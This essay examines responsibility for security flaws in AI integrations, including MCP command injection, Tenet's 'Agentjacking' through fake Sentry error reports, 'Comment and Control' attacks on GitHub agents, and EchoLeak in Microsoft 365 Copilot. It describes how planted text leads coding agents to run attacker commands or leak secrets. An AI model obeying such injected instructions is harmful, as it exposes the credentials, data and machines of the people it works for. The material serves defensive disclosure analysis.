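Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, partly agreed. He told Muncaster that the problem looked more like a failure by applications to check their input than a bug in the protocol. But he thought Anthropic's position left the repair to be made at "thousands of integration points", and he expected misconfigured products to persist for years.

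Flowise is the most awkward case for Anthropic because its developers had tried to do what the policy asks. They allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX still got through in one step because the approved commands included general-purpose programs that can be told to run other programs. The case shows that a competent team can get the check wrong, which is a good argument for a safer default in the kit. It doesn't show that a correct check is impossible, so flyingpenguin goes too far in taking it as proof that developers can't make the design safe. Cantina recommends that the user pick a server from an approved list and the application supply the full command, which would leave an outsider no command to alter.

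### OX's four proposals

OX asked Anthropic for four changes, and Anthropic declined all of them. Each would have made some attacks harder but had some drawbacks for existing products.

Under "manifest-only execution", the kit would start only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares in advance what the server is and how to start it, instead of running any command it was given. Applications that pass a command directly, as LangChain's maths example does, would stop working until their developers wrote manifests. The change would help only if outsiders could not supply their own manifests.

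OX also wanted the kit to block high-risk programs by default and allow only approved commands. But many local servers start through general-purpose programs such as Python or npx, a tool that runs JavaScript packages. Blocking those programs would break ordinary servers, while allowing them would leave open the route OX had used against Flowise and Upsonic. VentureBeat described a similar problem as the strongest technical argument on Anthropic's side. Cleaning up stdio commands, it said, would either break the connection or move the attack one layer down.

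A third proposal was a "dangerous mode" setting that developers would have to switch on before using stdio with arguments that can change. Existing applications that use stdio this way would fail after an update until someone added the setting. Developers who needed the feature would probably switch it on and remain exposed. Still, this looks like the easiest of the four changes to make, and it would directly warn the developers concerned, who may never read a security policy.

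OX's last proposal was that marketplaces for MCP servers require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified. OX had uploaded a harmless test version of a malicious server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. The requirement would shut out authors who could not or would not verify their identity, and it would need the cooperation of companies that run marketplaces independently of Anthropic. It would not stop an attacker who enters a command on an application's settings page.

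A single change in the kits would have protected new applications from the start and reached projects that OX Security never contacted. OX claimed that it would also instantly protect every downstream project, but each project would first have to adopt the new version, and developers tend to put off updates that break their product.

### Who governs MCP now

By the time OX wrote to Anthropic, the company was no longer the sole owner of MCP. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic donated the protocol in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Willison wrote that the new foundation started with "platinum" members, whose memberships cost $350,000 each, including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Block and Bloomberg.

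The process for reporting MCP flaws changed after the protocol's ownership did. Researchers could report flaws in the MCP code to Anthropic's own disclosure programme until 19 February 2026, when, according to a researcher who publishes as felixbillieres, the MCP repositories left the programme. The researcher notes that reports should now go through GitHub. OX's report reached Anthropic in January, before this change, and the dispute continued afterwards.

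Under the current policy, maintainers who receive a report about their kit assess whether the other official kits have the same flaw, then work with those kits' maintainers so that fixes and advisories can come out together. If the cause is in the specification, they raise it with the specification's maintainers. A Security Interest Group handles questions that don't belong to any single repository, but it leaves guides to securing particular products to their makers.

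This procedure should help when everyone agrees that a flaw exists. It has not changed the design that OX complained about, since the policy still treats launching a local server as a matter of trust between the two programs. A researcher can now take the question to a foundation with several large members, but judging by their notes from March 2026, the maintainers saw stdio much as Anthropic did.

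The US National Security Agency has also called for changes to the protocol itself. Its May guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns against treating MCP's risks as isolated problems that can be patched at one endpoint, and recommends reworking the whole life cycle, starting with the protocol's design. The passage deals with broader risks, such as agents calling new tools on their own and trusting one another's output, so it supports OX's general approach more than any of its four proposals.

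### The archived SQLite server

Anthropic had refused an earlier report for a different reason. Along with the protocol, it had published several *reference servers*, examples that showed developers how to connect an AI application to common software. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an ordinary SQL injection flaw in the server for SQLite, a widely used database program.

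In Trend Micro's example, a support desk's AI agent reads customers' tickets from the database. An attacker submits a ticket that uses the flaw to create a second ticket, already marked "open" and containing instructions for the agent. The agent treats open tickets as trusted, so it follows the instructions and emails customer data to the attacker. A conventional programming error thus lets the attacker deliver an indirect prompt injection that bypasses any checks on new tickets.

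Unlike prompt injection, the database error had a well-known root-cause fix, the parameterised query. But Anthropic had archived the code on 29 May 2025 and no longer maintained it. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June, and Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and so "out of scope". It planned no patch. By then, developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times.

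Anthropic had some grounds for refusing. As Trend Micro acknowledges, the code carried a clear notice that it was an example and unsuitable for production use. The reference servers' *Security Policy* makes the same point and excludes them from vulnerability reporting. Correcting the original would not have updated the copies, because the owner of each copy has to bring in the new code, but it would have given those owners a tested fix and a reason to check. Trend Micro published repair instructions instead, and owners had to find out for themselves that they needed them. How many copies were in real use is unknown.

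Download figures for a similar server suggest that labels and archiving don't stop people from using example code. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found an SQL injection flaw in the reference server for Postgres, another database. Anthropic withdrew that server in July 2025, but a month later its package still had 21,000 downloads a week. Another developer had fixed the flaw in a separate copy, but anyone who kept downloading the original still got the flawed version.

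The maintainers do seem to have repaired the reference server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code. In January 2026 SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reported that flaws in this server affected default installations released before 18 December 2025, according to Cyata, the security company that found them. The cut-off date implies that a corrected version came out then. The SQLite server's archived status therefore seems to have mattered more than its being a reference server.

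### A login flaw that the maintainers fixed

In September 2026 the maintainers of the official Python kit announced a flaw that they accepted as their own. An application built on the kit sometimes has to log in to an outside service before it can use an MCP server. It gets the login service's address from the MCP server, and the affected versions of the kit did not always check that address. A malicious server could supply an address under the attacker's control, and the application would send its login credentials there. The attacker could then use them to access the real service with all the application's permissions.

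The security company Cycode reported the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). The maintainers fixed it in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, whose release notes of 7 September mentioned the new checks. The SDK now determines the expected login service and rejects any service with a different name. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 when the application logs in by itself, and 6.5 when a person must start the login.

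This was easier to accept as a flaw than the stdio behaviour, because the kit was supposed to send credentials to the genuine login service and sometimes sent them elsewhere. Fixing this did not remove a feature that honest developers relied on. With stdio, the kit launched exactly the program the application had named, and the two sides disagreed about whether it should have.

Despite this agreement, the fix was neither fast nor automatic. felixbillieres had earlier reported a closely related weakness to Anthropic, which confirmed that the attack was viable but closed the report as a duplicate. The MCP project was already discussing the missing check in public, so there was no embargo to keep. For applications that log in without a person, the upgrade had no effect until developers also named the expected login service in their own code. Version 1.30.0 included a warning about this, but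 Python hides that type of warning by default.

Developers also had to clear old login registrations and replace the credentials of any application that might have connected to a malicious server. The upstream maintainers could fix the kit, but they could not take these steps for the applications built on it.

### One mistake in five organisations' servers

Flaws in MCP servers can also follow the horizontal pattern, with no shared code to correct. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports five such cases. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had found the flaw in the servers of Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

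The flaw is *server-side request forgery*. An AI agent gives the MCP server a web address or part of one, and the server sends a request there without checking where it leads. An attacker who can influence the agent, for example through an indirect prompt injection, can use the server to reach internal systems that are closed to outsiders.

The repairs differed because the servers worked differently. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses to its MCP Toolbox for Databases, along with a guard against attackers changing where an address leads after it has been checked. Weaviate restricted the relevant settings to Google's own addresses. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, one of which already checked addresses while the other accepted any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so in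 this case the adaptation introduced the flaw.

Mohiuddin had argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five cases fit his prediction, and Google confirmed one of them in a published advisory that credits him. But he went looking for this flaw and chose where to look, so the cases don't show how common it is. Server-side request forgery is also older than MCP, and programmers make the same mistake in ordinary web services.

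A stricter specification might still reduce the problem. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Mohiuddin argues that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements. This seems to conflict with Cantina's description of the approval rule for local servers as a formal requirement on applications, though that rule does not tell a server's author to check web addresses. Each operator would still have to make its own repairs, and Mohiuddin said in October that five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had unresolved findings.

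## What happened when the flaw lay between a business service and an AI agent?

In the Model Context Protocol disputes, the researchers could at least point to code they wanted changed. In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security reported an attack that combined two companies' products, both working as designed. The attack used Sentry, which collects error reports from its customers' websites and apps, and whichever AI coding agent the customer's developers used to read those reports.

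### How a fake error report becomes a command

A website that uses Sentry contains a key called a Data Source Name (DSN). When something breaks on the page, the visitor's browser uses the key to send Sentry a report. The key allows adding reports but not reading them. Every visitor's browser needs the key, so it sits in the page's public code, which Sentry's documentation describes as safe. Anyone could copy the key and send false reports, but these were mostly a nuisance when only people read the reports.

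Many developers now let a coding agent read error reports through Sentry's MCP server. The Hacker News (2026) describes how Tenet used this connection. The attacker sends Sentry an invented error with a "Resolution" section that looks like Sentry's own advice and contains a command. When a developer later asks the agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the false report, mistakes the command for a recommended fix and runs it with the developer's permissions. Tenet called the attack "Agentjacking" and reported that it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

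This is an indirect prompt injection, like LayerX's calendar attack, but the attacker needs even less access because anyone who visits a website can find its Sentry key. Responsibility is also more divided. In LayerX's case, Anthropic ran the application that connected the two extensions. Here, Sentry supplies the text and another company's agent runs the command, using command-line access unrelated to Sentry.

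Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) attributes the attack to the connection between Sentry's open reporting and its MCP server, which passes the reports to agents as trusted output. It attributes the underlying weakness, that agents follow the reports, to "a limitation of the models themselves", and the models and the connection have different owners.

### What Tenet's figures count

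Tenet searched public sources, such as website code and code-sharing sites, and found 2,388 organisations with keys that could be used to submit false reports. Of these, 71 had sites among the million most visited. An organisation was at risk only if its developers had also connected an agent to Sentry and let that agent run commands, and Tenet could not tell from its search how many had.

Tenet planted errors containing instructions to download and run a test package it controlled, to see whether agents would follow them. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the package, including one at a technology company valued at about $250 billion. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that a cloud-security vendor was affected.

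Tenet's test ran on real developers' machines at live organisations. Tenet described the testing as "controlled", which is accurate for the package itself, because it was built to do little damage. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, a repost of a Cyber Security News article, the package examined the developer's settings and network connections, checked the size of files that usually hold passwords, and sent a summary to Tenet's server. Pinggy, a company that makes networking tools, wrote that the organisations had consented, but the other accounts of the research do not mention consent. Whether Tenet had permission affects how far others should copy its method.

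Tenet's best-known figure is an 85% success rate. The Hacker News describes it as a rate "against injected errors", so it appears to be the share of planted errors in the tests that led an agent to run Tenet's code. It does not mean that 85% of the 2,388 organisations were vulnerable.

Later accounts differ on which tests the rate covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* applies it to several popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies it to Claude Code alone. A second article under Callahan's byline, which appears to belong to an AI writer at the news site Forkast, applies it to more than 100 organisations.

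The test's design suggests that the 85% rate may not describe live organisations. Tenet learned of a success when the package contacted its server. If nothing arrived, the agent might have refused the command, or the developer might never have asked it about the error. Tenet could not easily have told these apart from outside, so it probably measured the rate on agents it was running itself, or left out errors that no agent seemed to have read. In either case, the rate estimates how often an agent obeys the command in a planted error once it has read the error. The chance that a particular company would fall victim is lower, by an unknown amount.

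Tenet also gave the agents detailed standing instructions to ignore untrusted data, but they still ran the code. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that the agent sees the command as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. A confirmation step may have worked better. Pinggy reports that most of the failed attempts involved agents that asked the developer before running an unfamiliar package, though its unsupported statement about consent is a reason to treat this claim with caution too.

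### Sentry's reply

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June 2026. According to *Agentjacking* (2026), an essay on AI agents that shares its title with several news reports, Sentry confirmed the report the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". The essay notes that this account of the reply comes from Tenet alone, and that Sentry had made no statement of its own by mid-June. TechSpective repeated the reply in August in an interview with Sternberg, so this isn't independent confirmation.

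Tenet's blog post is dated 9 June, six days after the report, and press coverage followed on 12 June. Hackread gives 17 June as the end of Tenet's testing period. If that is right, Tenet was still testing eight days after it published the method. Hackread's date may be a mistake, since Callahan gives 17 June as the day of disclosure.

Sentry had a reasonable argument that browsers must be able to send it reports without logging in, because their users are usually just visitors to the customer's site. Sentry also can't reject every report that contains a command. Pinggy explains that genuine error messages often include code, which makes them hard to distinguish from an attacker's text. According to HEAL Security, Sentry suggested that the makers of AI models should deal with the problem in software that sits between the model and the data it reads.

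That argument applies to incoming reports, but Sentry also makes the MCP server that passes them on to agents. It could have marked the fields that strangers can write to, or removed the formatting that made the false advice look like Sentry's own. Neither change would fix the root cause. Tenet tried to warn agents in advance and failed, which suggests that some agents would ignore the marks too.

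Sentry did make one change, adding a filter for all its customers that blocks a particular piece of text Tenet had used in its tests. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, reports that the filter was in place by 12 June. It probably stopped mainly Tenet's own test and exact copies of it, because an attacker could use different words. Callahan adds that the attack has no CVE number, so a company that relies on the public CVE catalogue to learn about flaws would not have found this one there.

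### Who else knew before publication

Sentry had referred the problem to AI model makers, so it matters whether Tenet had told them too. Tenet's post included a disclosure timeline, according to TechSpective, but the press accounts mention only the report to Sentry.

| Party | What it could change | Told before 9 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry | How its MCP server presents text from outsiders | Yes, on 3 June |
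| Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor's maker | When the agent must ask before it runs a command | Not stated in the press accounts |
| The 2,388 exposed organisations | Whether an agent reads Sentry reports, and what it may run | Not stated in the press accounts |

Tenet may have contacted some of these parties without the press reporting it. If it didn't, the companies best placed to add a confirmation step learned of the attack when everyone else did. The exposed organisations had even more reason to want a warning, because they could have disconnected their agents from Sentry the same day without waiting for any vendor.

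According to HEAL Security, the test package labelled its messages to Tenet's server as a security scan for responsible disclosure. Someone inspecting outgoing traffic at an organisation where the package ran might have noticed the label. But the label is a poor substitute for a report, and it reached only organisations whose agents had already obeyed the instruction to run the package.

When Tenet disclosed the flaw publicly, it also released *agent-jackstop*, a free set of protective settings for Claude Code and Cursor, to help deployers. As Callahan describes them, the settings let the agent contact only approved internet addresses, which would block the download of a malicious package and the theft of data. They also make the agent ask before it runs a command and keep it out of folders where developers store passwords. The agent may still treat a false report as real, but the settings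 limit what it can do as a result. Deployers can apply them without help from Sentry or the agent's maker. The settings do not cover Codex, although Tenet had found it vulnerable.

The report to Sentry also did not cover other services that are open in the same way. TechSpective names Cloudflare and Datadog, which also give websites a public key for sending in reports. In August, Tenet's researchers told DEF CON, a large hacking conference, that about 27% of Fortune 1000 companies were exposed through Cloudflare's MCP connection alone, according to Callahan. Even a complete fix at Sentry would not have removed that exposure. In CERT/CC's terms, the weakness is horizontal both among the services that supply the text and among the agents that read it.

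Sternberg did not think Sentry's answer settled the matter, but he accepted that no single company could see the whole problem. He told TechSpective that Anthropic does not know enough about each customer's business to judge every command, such as whether a new package is one the customer wants. Sentry cannot see what an agent does with a report after receiving it. He compared the situation to the early years of cloud computing, when vendors and customers took a long time to agree on where the vendor's duties ended. The Next Web wrote in a heading that nobody wanted to take responsibility for the fix.

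### "Comment and Control"

Two months earlier, another researcher, security engineer Aonan Guan, had reported a very similar weakness to the makers of the agents. He published the attack in April 2026 and called it "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* says he confirmed it against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

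Developers run these agents inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on the code a team keeps on GitHub. An agent might check a proposed change or sort the problems that users report. To do this, it reads text written by other people, and on a public project that can be almost anyone. The job may also hold secret keys that give access to other services. Guan showed that planted text could make the agents reveal such keys.

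Guan first found the weakness in Anthropic's product. According to what appears to be his own write-up on ThreatCluster, he then worked with Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong to try the same kind of attack on the other agents. The weakness affected several vendors' products, so each vendor had to deal with its own.

Anthropic raised the report's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which counts as critical, and paid Guan $100. It told him that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It then blocked one command, which lists the programs running on a computer, and added security advice to the documentation.

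Like Sentry's filter, blocking a single command closes the route the researcher had shown but may leave others open. Anthropic had more options than Sentry, though, because it made the agent and could decide which commands the agent may use and when a person has to approve them. Anthropic's statement about prompt injection is useful to customers who read it before installing the product, but less so to those who installed it earlier and have no reason to look at the documentation again.

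GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. A payment suggests that the company considered the report valid, but does not show what the company changed. Neither they nor Anthropic published a security advisory or obtained a CVE number. The Next Web points out that this left people using older versions unaware of the risk. If Guan had not published his own account, customers might not have known to replace keys that could have been exposed.

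GitHub makes one of the agents and also runs the site where strangers write the comments. It can't stop accepting outsiders' comments, because public projects depend on them, just as Sentry can't stop accepting error reports. But Guan's findings concerned the agents, and all three of their makers paid him, while Tenet reported to Sentry, the service that supplied the text, and Sentry declined. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and companies run their reward programmes differently. Still, reporting a flaw in an agent makes it harder for the agent's maker to reply that the fault lies in somebody else's product.

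### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A case from 2025 went much better. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that an outsider could steal some of this information by emailing an employee, and named the flaw EchoLeak.

The email contained instructions for the assistant, worded as though they were meant for the employee who received it. The employee did not have to open it. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's internal files. The planted instructions then made Copilot leak confidential details through the web address of an image, as in the ChatGPT flaw that Rehberger had reported two years earlier.

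Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public in June. The flaw received a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 and said that no customers had been affected.

Ownership was clear mainly because Microsoft ran every part of the product that handled the data. Its assistant retrieved the email and placed it beside the customer's files, and its interface displayed the image. Microsoft had also already decided that Copilot should resist this kind of attack. It had built a filter to catch planted instructions and had restricted outside links and images, but Aim Labs found ways around these defenses. Microsoft could therefore compare what the product did with what it was supposed to do. Sentry had no such standard for its service, because it had never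 promised to keep commands out of error reports.

The customer's choices also mattered less. Anthropic had pointed to the user's configuration in the calendar case. But Microsoft sells its email-reading assistant as one finished product, so an employee who received the attacker's message had not combined separate products.

One important part of Copilot, the models it ran on, did come from another company, OpenAI. A model that could reliably separate instructions from data would have prevented EchoLeak, so Microsoft could have referred Aim Labs to OpenAI, much as Sentry referred Tenet to the makers of AI models. Microsoft did not need to, because it could stop the confidential details from leaving Copilot whatever the model did.

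## Why does each party say the flaw is someone else's, and when is it right?

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak even though part of the problem lay in OpenAI's model. Other companies declined reports because they believed they had made no mistake, and some of them had a good case. But a company that made no mistake may still be the only one that can stop an attack, or the only one that knows which customers to warn. Four separate questions help to judge a refusal:

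- Who introduced the weakness?
- Who can remove it?
- Who can reduce the harm soonest and at least cost?
- Who can warn the people exposed?

One party may have introduced a flaw, while another can fix it, a third can limit the damage, and a fourth can identify who is affected. Suppose a software supplier builds a database server for AI assistants by copying an old example, including its SQL injection flaw, and the furniture retailer installs the server from a marketplace. The example's author introduced the flaw, but only the supplier can fix its copy, because correcting the example would not change it. In the meantime, the retailer can limit the damage within minutes by removing the assistant's ability to send email. The supplier may not know who uses its server, but the marketplace may have a record of who installed it.

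| Flaw | Who introduced it | Who can remove it | Who can reduce the harm soonest | Who can warn the people exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied database server (invented example) | Author of the original example | Supplier that maintains the copy | Retailer | Marketplace |
| False error reports in Sentry | Model providers, and Sentry through its MCP server | Nobody yet | Companies whose agents read Sentry reports | Sentry |
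| Calendar and Desktop Commander together | No single party | Nobody completely | User, by removing either one | Anthropic |
| Commands launched through MCP's stdio settings | Designers of the official kits | Kit maintainers and product makers | Product makers, by closing the settings to outsiders | Product makers |

The party able to act on a flaw may not be the one with a legal duty to do so. The user or deployer can often act fastest, because disconnecting a tool doesn't require new code, but they have to know about the problem first. A vendor that leaves protection to its customers therefore has more reason to warn them, and it can do so without accepting blame or writing a fix.

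### "It works as intended"

A vulnerability is usually a gap between what a product does and what its maker meant it to do. If there is no gap, a "fix" changes the product's intended behaviour and may break the work of people who rely on it. Anthropic could make this argument about MCP's stdio settings. OX Security, its main critic, agreed on the facts, and OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the behaviour an architectural decision, not a traditional coding error.

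A company that calls a reported flaw a feature accepts that it introduced the behaviour, and usually that it could change it. It has to show that the change would hurt users more than it would protect them. Desktop Commander's author could show this easily, since an extension for running commands is useless if it can't run them. OpenAI had a weaker case when it called ChatGPT's image loading a feature, because its later checks made the feature safer without removing images.

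### "It is outside our threat model"

No product can withstand every attacker, so developers have to decide which attacks to defend against. Otherwise, a researcher could report that someone who already controls a computer can misuse the programs on it, and every developer would have to treat that as a flaw to fix.

Anthropic gave a version of this answer to the security company Immersive Labs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks developers whether they trust a project's folder before it applies the settings stored there. Those settings can include MCP servers for it to start. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes an attack on a developer who has trusted a project and then opens someone else's malicious proposed change. The change can include its own settings, and Claude Code will apply them without asking again. Anthropic replied that trust in a folder covers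 whatever the developer later brings into it. It pointed out that Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, follows the same rule, and concluded that the attack "does not cross a security boundary".

The comparison with VS Code supports Anthropic's reply, because developers who use both products have reason to expect the same behaviour. But the reply also depends on what developers think they are agreeing to. Someone who trusts their own team's project may not have decided to trust a stranger's proposed change, and developers routinely examine such changes.

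A useful test is whether the attack gives the attacker anything new. A malicious local MCP server that can already run code on the user's computer gains little from another way to do so. But if an attacker who could only propose a change ends up running a program on the developer's machine, the threat model has left out something important.

### "That part isn't ours"

A company that builds on someone else's component often can't fix it properly. The company may not have the source code, and it would have to redo its own fix whenever the component changed. The owner can fix the component once for everyone, as PluginLab did with its login service.

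A company that builds a product with someone else's component can reasonably refer a researcher to the component's owner if that owner exists, can act and receives the report. But the company chose the component and decides which version to include, and it can usually update the component, limit what it does or remove it. Even when the flaw is entirely in the component, the company may be the only party able to deliver the fix to its users.

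### "The user allowed it"

Users and deployers know what they want a connection for, which vendors often don't. An assistant that kept overruling its owner's choices would be useless for many jobs, and people who see too many permission prompts may start approving them without reading. Anthropic relied partly on the user's choices when it declined LayerX's report about the calendar attack.

This argument works only if the permission covered what happened. The user in LayerX's example had allowed Claude to read a calendar and run programs, but it is much less clear that they had agreed to let a stranger use a calendar entry to choose which programs to run. The vendor also bears more responsibility when the risky setting is the default.

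The person who gave permission may not be the one harmed, either. If the furniture retailer's assistant leaks the hotel's complaint, the leak harms the hotel, which never saw a permission screen.

### "Nobody can fix this here"

Sentry said the flaw involving false error reports was someone else's, and it was largely right about who could remove it. A partial filter can also give customers false confidence.

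The model provider can give much the same answer. Every party may then be right about the root cause while none adds the available protections. Microsoft, by contrast, stopped EchoLeak without fixing the root cause. The argument is a good reason not to promise a complete fix, but it has little bearing on whether a company should reduce the harm or warn its customers.

### What 264 companies put in their policies

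A company can set out its position before anyone finds a flaw by publishing a policy that tells researchers which reports it will accept and where to send them. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), all at the University of Edinburgh, studied these policies at 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They drew their sample from product lists in nine AI-related categories compiled by Gartner, a market-research company. They searched for each vendor's policy in standard website security files, on platforms that run bug bounties (payments for valid reports) and through web search engines, then checked the vendor's own website.

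They found no reporting channel, not even a security email address, at 96 vendors (36%). For the other 168, they collected the documents and sorted their contents by hand. Only 48 vendors, 18% of all vendors in the sample, explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They divided the relevant text from those 48 into 422 passages and labelled what each covered. Two researchers labelled 100 passages independently and agreed closely.

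Model providers were better prepared than most. 48% of them mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no channel for receiving reports. The gap matters for flaws in combined products because a researcher may first notice the problem in an application whose maker has no such channel.

Policies treated two well-known attacks on models quite differently. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 cases where a policy took a position on it (71%). *Jailbreaking*, in which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules, was in scope in 3 of 11 (27%). This difference makes some sense. Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, whereas an indirect prompt injection lets an outsider harm somebody else.

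The 71% figure leaves out every vendor that took no position. Of all 264 vendors, at most ten (about 4%) expressly accepted reports of prompt injection.

Vendors were more consistent when they described a flaw by its result. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it, as did all eight that mentioned actions beyond a user's permissions. So a researcher may do better to report that an outsider can read customer records than to report a prompt injection, even if both descriptions are accurate. But Piao and colleagues studied written policies, not real reports, so they could not test whether the wording changes a vendor's decision.

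The vendors' stated reasons for excluding AI flaws overlap with the refusals in individual disputes:

| Reason for exclusion | Vendors giving it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated security impact | 8 | Asana |
| Expected behaviour of the model | 7 | Skyscanner |
| Researchers cannot reproduce it consistently | 5 | Meta |
| The risk is low | 4 | GitHub |
| The vendor cannot patch it | 2 | OpenAI |

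OpenAI was one of the few vendors to put in writing that it couldn't repair a flaw. It argued that model security problems don't suit a bug bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google made a similar argument about abuse, which it said was often inherent to a product's features, and gave researchers a separate channel for reporting it. Piao and colleagues take these statements to mean that vendors are selling products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly.

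That conclusion is fair for the underlying weakness, but a maker may still be able to remove some dangers from a feature that can never be perfectly safe. Piao and colleagues also describe a more hopeful view, in which safeguards improve with time and attention, and cite Anthropic's decision to pay for jailbreaks as an example.

They point out that a flaw in an application may come from a third-party model that the application's maker doesn't control, and that researchers may not know which model it uses. They recommend that the maker either forward relevant reports to the model provider or publish a list of the AI services it depends on, with directions to each provider's policy. Publishing a list is less work for the maker, but leaves the researcher to work out which supplier is at fault. Forwarding reports gives that job to the maker, which knows how its product is built.

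A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. The study counts 115 vendors as silent on the subject, including Cursor, which had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Only seven vendors explicitly rejected all AI reports. These figures may not describe very small vendors or current policies, because Gartner's lists favour established products and the study's record of policy changes ends in August 2025.

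### Anomaly and the hijacked server

A later dispute over OpenCode, a popular AI coding agent, shows how a company can fix a flaw while denying that it was one. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, lets developers connect the agent to remote MCP servers. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), when a server requires a login, it supplies the web address of the login page, and OpenCode opens it in the developer's browser. On Windows, OpenCode did this through a helper package called *open*, which put the address inside a system command without properly separating the two. A malicious server could supply an address that contained its own command, and the developer's computer would run that command with the developer's permissions.

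The attack worked only when the developer started the login. It affected Windows, including the Linux environment that runs inside it, but not Macs or ordinary Linux computers.

Pillar Security, which found the flaw, reported it privately on 29 August 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, writes that Anomaly confirmed receipt about a month later but said malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. Anomaly released a corrected version on 28 September. It described the change as tidying the code that opens the browser, and neither that description nor the release notes mentioned security. Pillar asked Anomaly to reconsider and request a CVE number, but Anomaly did not request one or publish an advisory. Pillar disclosed the flaw on 19 October and proposed a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

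Anomaly's security policy places MCP servers that a user configures "outside our trust boundary". A reasonable argument for this is that the user chooses the servers and Anomaly can't vet them all. A malicious server could also try to mislead the agent through the ordinary results of its tools, so a user who connects to one is already taking a serious risk.

But the argument that protects the official MCP kits doesn't apply here. A local server already runs on the user's computer, while a remote server runs elsewhere and, in this attack, gained the ability to run code on the developer's machine directly through OpenCode's mistake. The developer's trust in the server may also have been justified at first. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could take over the server later, or acquire its web domain after the original owner gave it up.

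Even the phrase "outside our trust boundary" counts against Anomaly. Ordinary security practice is to be most careful with information from outside a program's trust boundary, but OpenCode passed the server's address to a system command without making it safe.

Others have treated similar flaws as vulnerabilities. In July 2025 an almost identical flaw in mcp-remote, a tool for connecting to MCP servers, received CVE-2025-6514. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes login flaws across many applications that connect to MCP servers. Those flaws led to four CVE numbers. Anomaly itself had published advisories in 2026 for other flaws that let attackers run code through OpenCode.

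The four questions separate what Anomaly did well from what it did badly. The unsafe command was in the *open* package, which Anomaly did not write. Someone had reported the risk to that project in 2023, and its maintainers fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode still used an older version. Only Anomaly could put the corrected package into OpenCode's official releases, and it did so within 30 days of Pillar's report. Until then, developers could reduce the risk by removing servers they had not vetted, but most had no way of knowing they should.

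Anomaly was also best placed to warn developers. Without a CVE number or an advisory, security scanners would not flag the affected versions of OpenCode, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Once a fix existed, Anomaly could easily have published an advisory telling developers to update, while still maintaining that malicious servers were the developer's responsibility. Instead, developers had to learn about the danger from Pillar's report or the news coverage, three weeks after the fix.

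### Microsoft's rule on third-party code

In December 2025, Microsoft gave up one of the usual grounds for refusal, that the faulty code belongs to someone else. Tom Gallagher, a vice president at Microsoft's security response centre, announced the policy, called "In Scope by Default", in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025). A critical flaw with a direct and demonstrable effect on Microsoft's online services can now earn a bounty, whether the code is Microsoft's, another company's or an open-source project's. If nobody else offers a bounty for the third-party code, Microsoft will. New online services are covered as soon as they are released.

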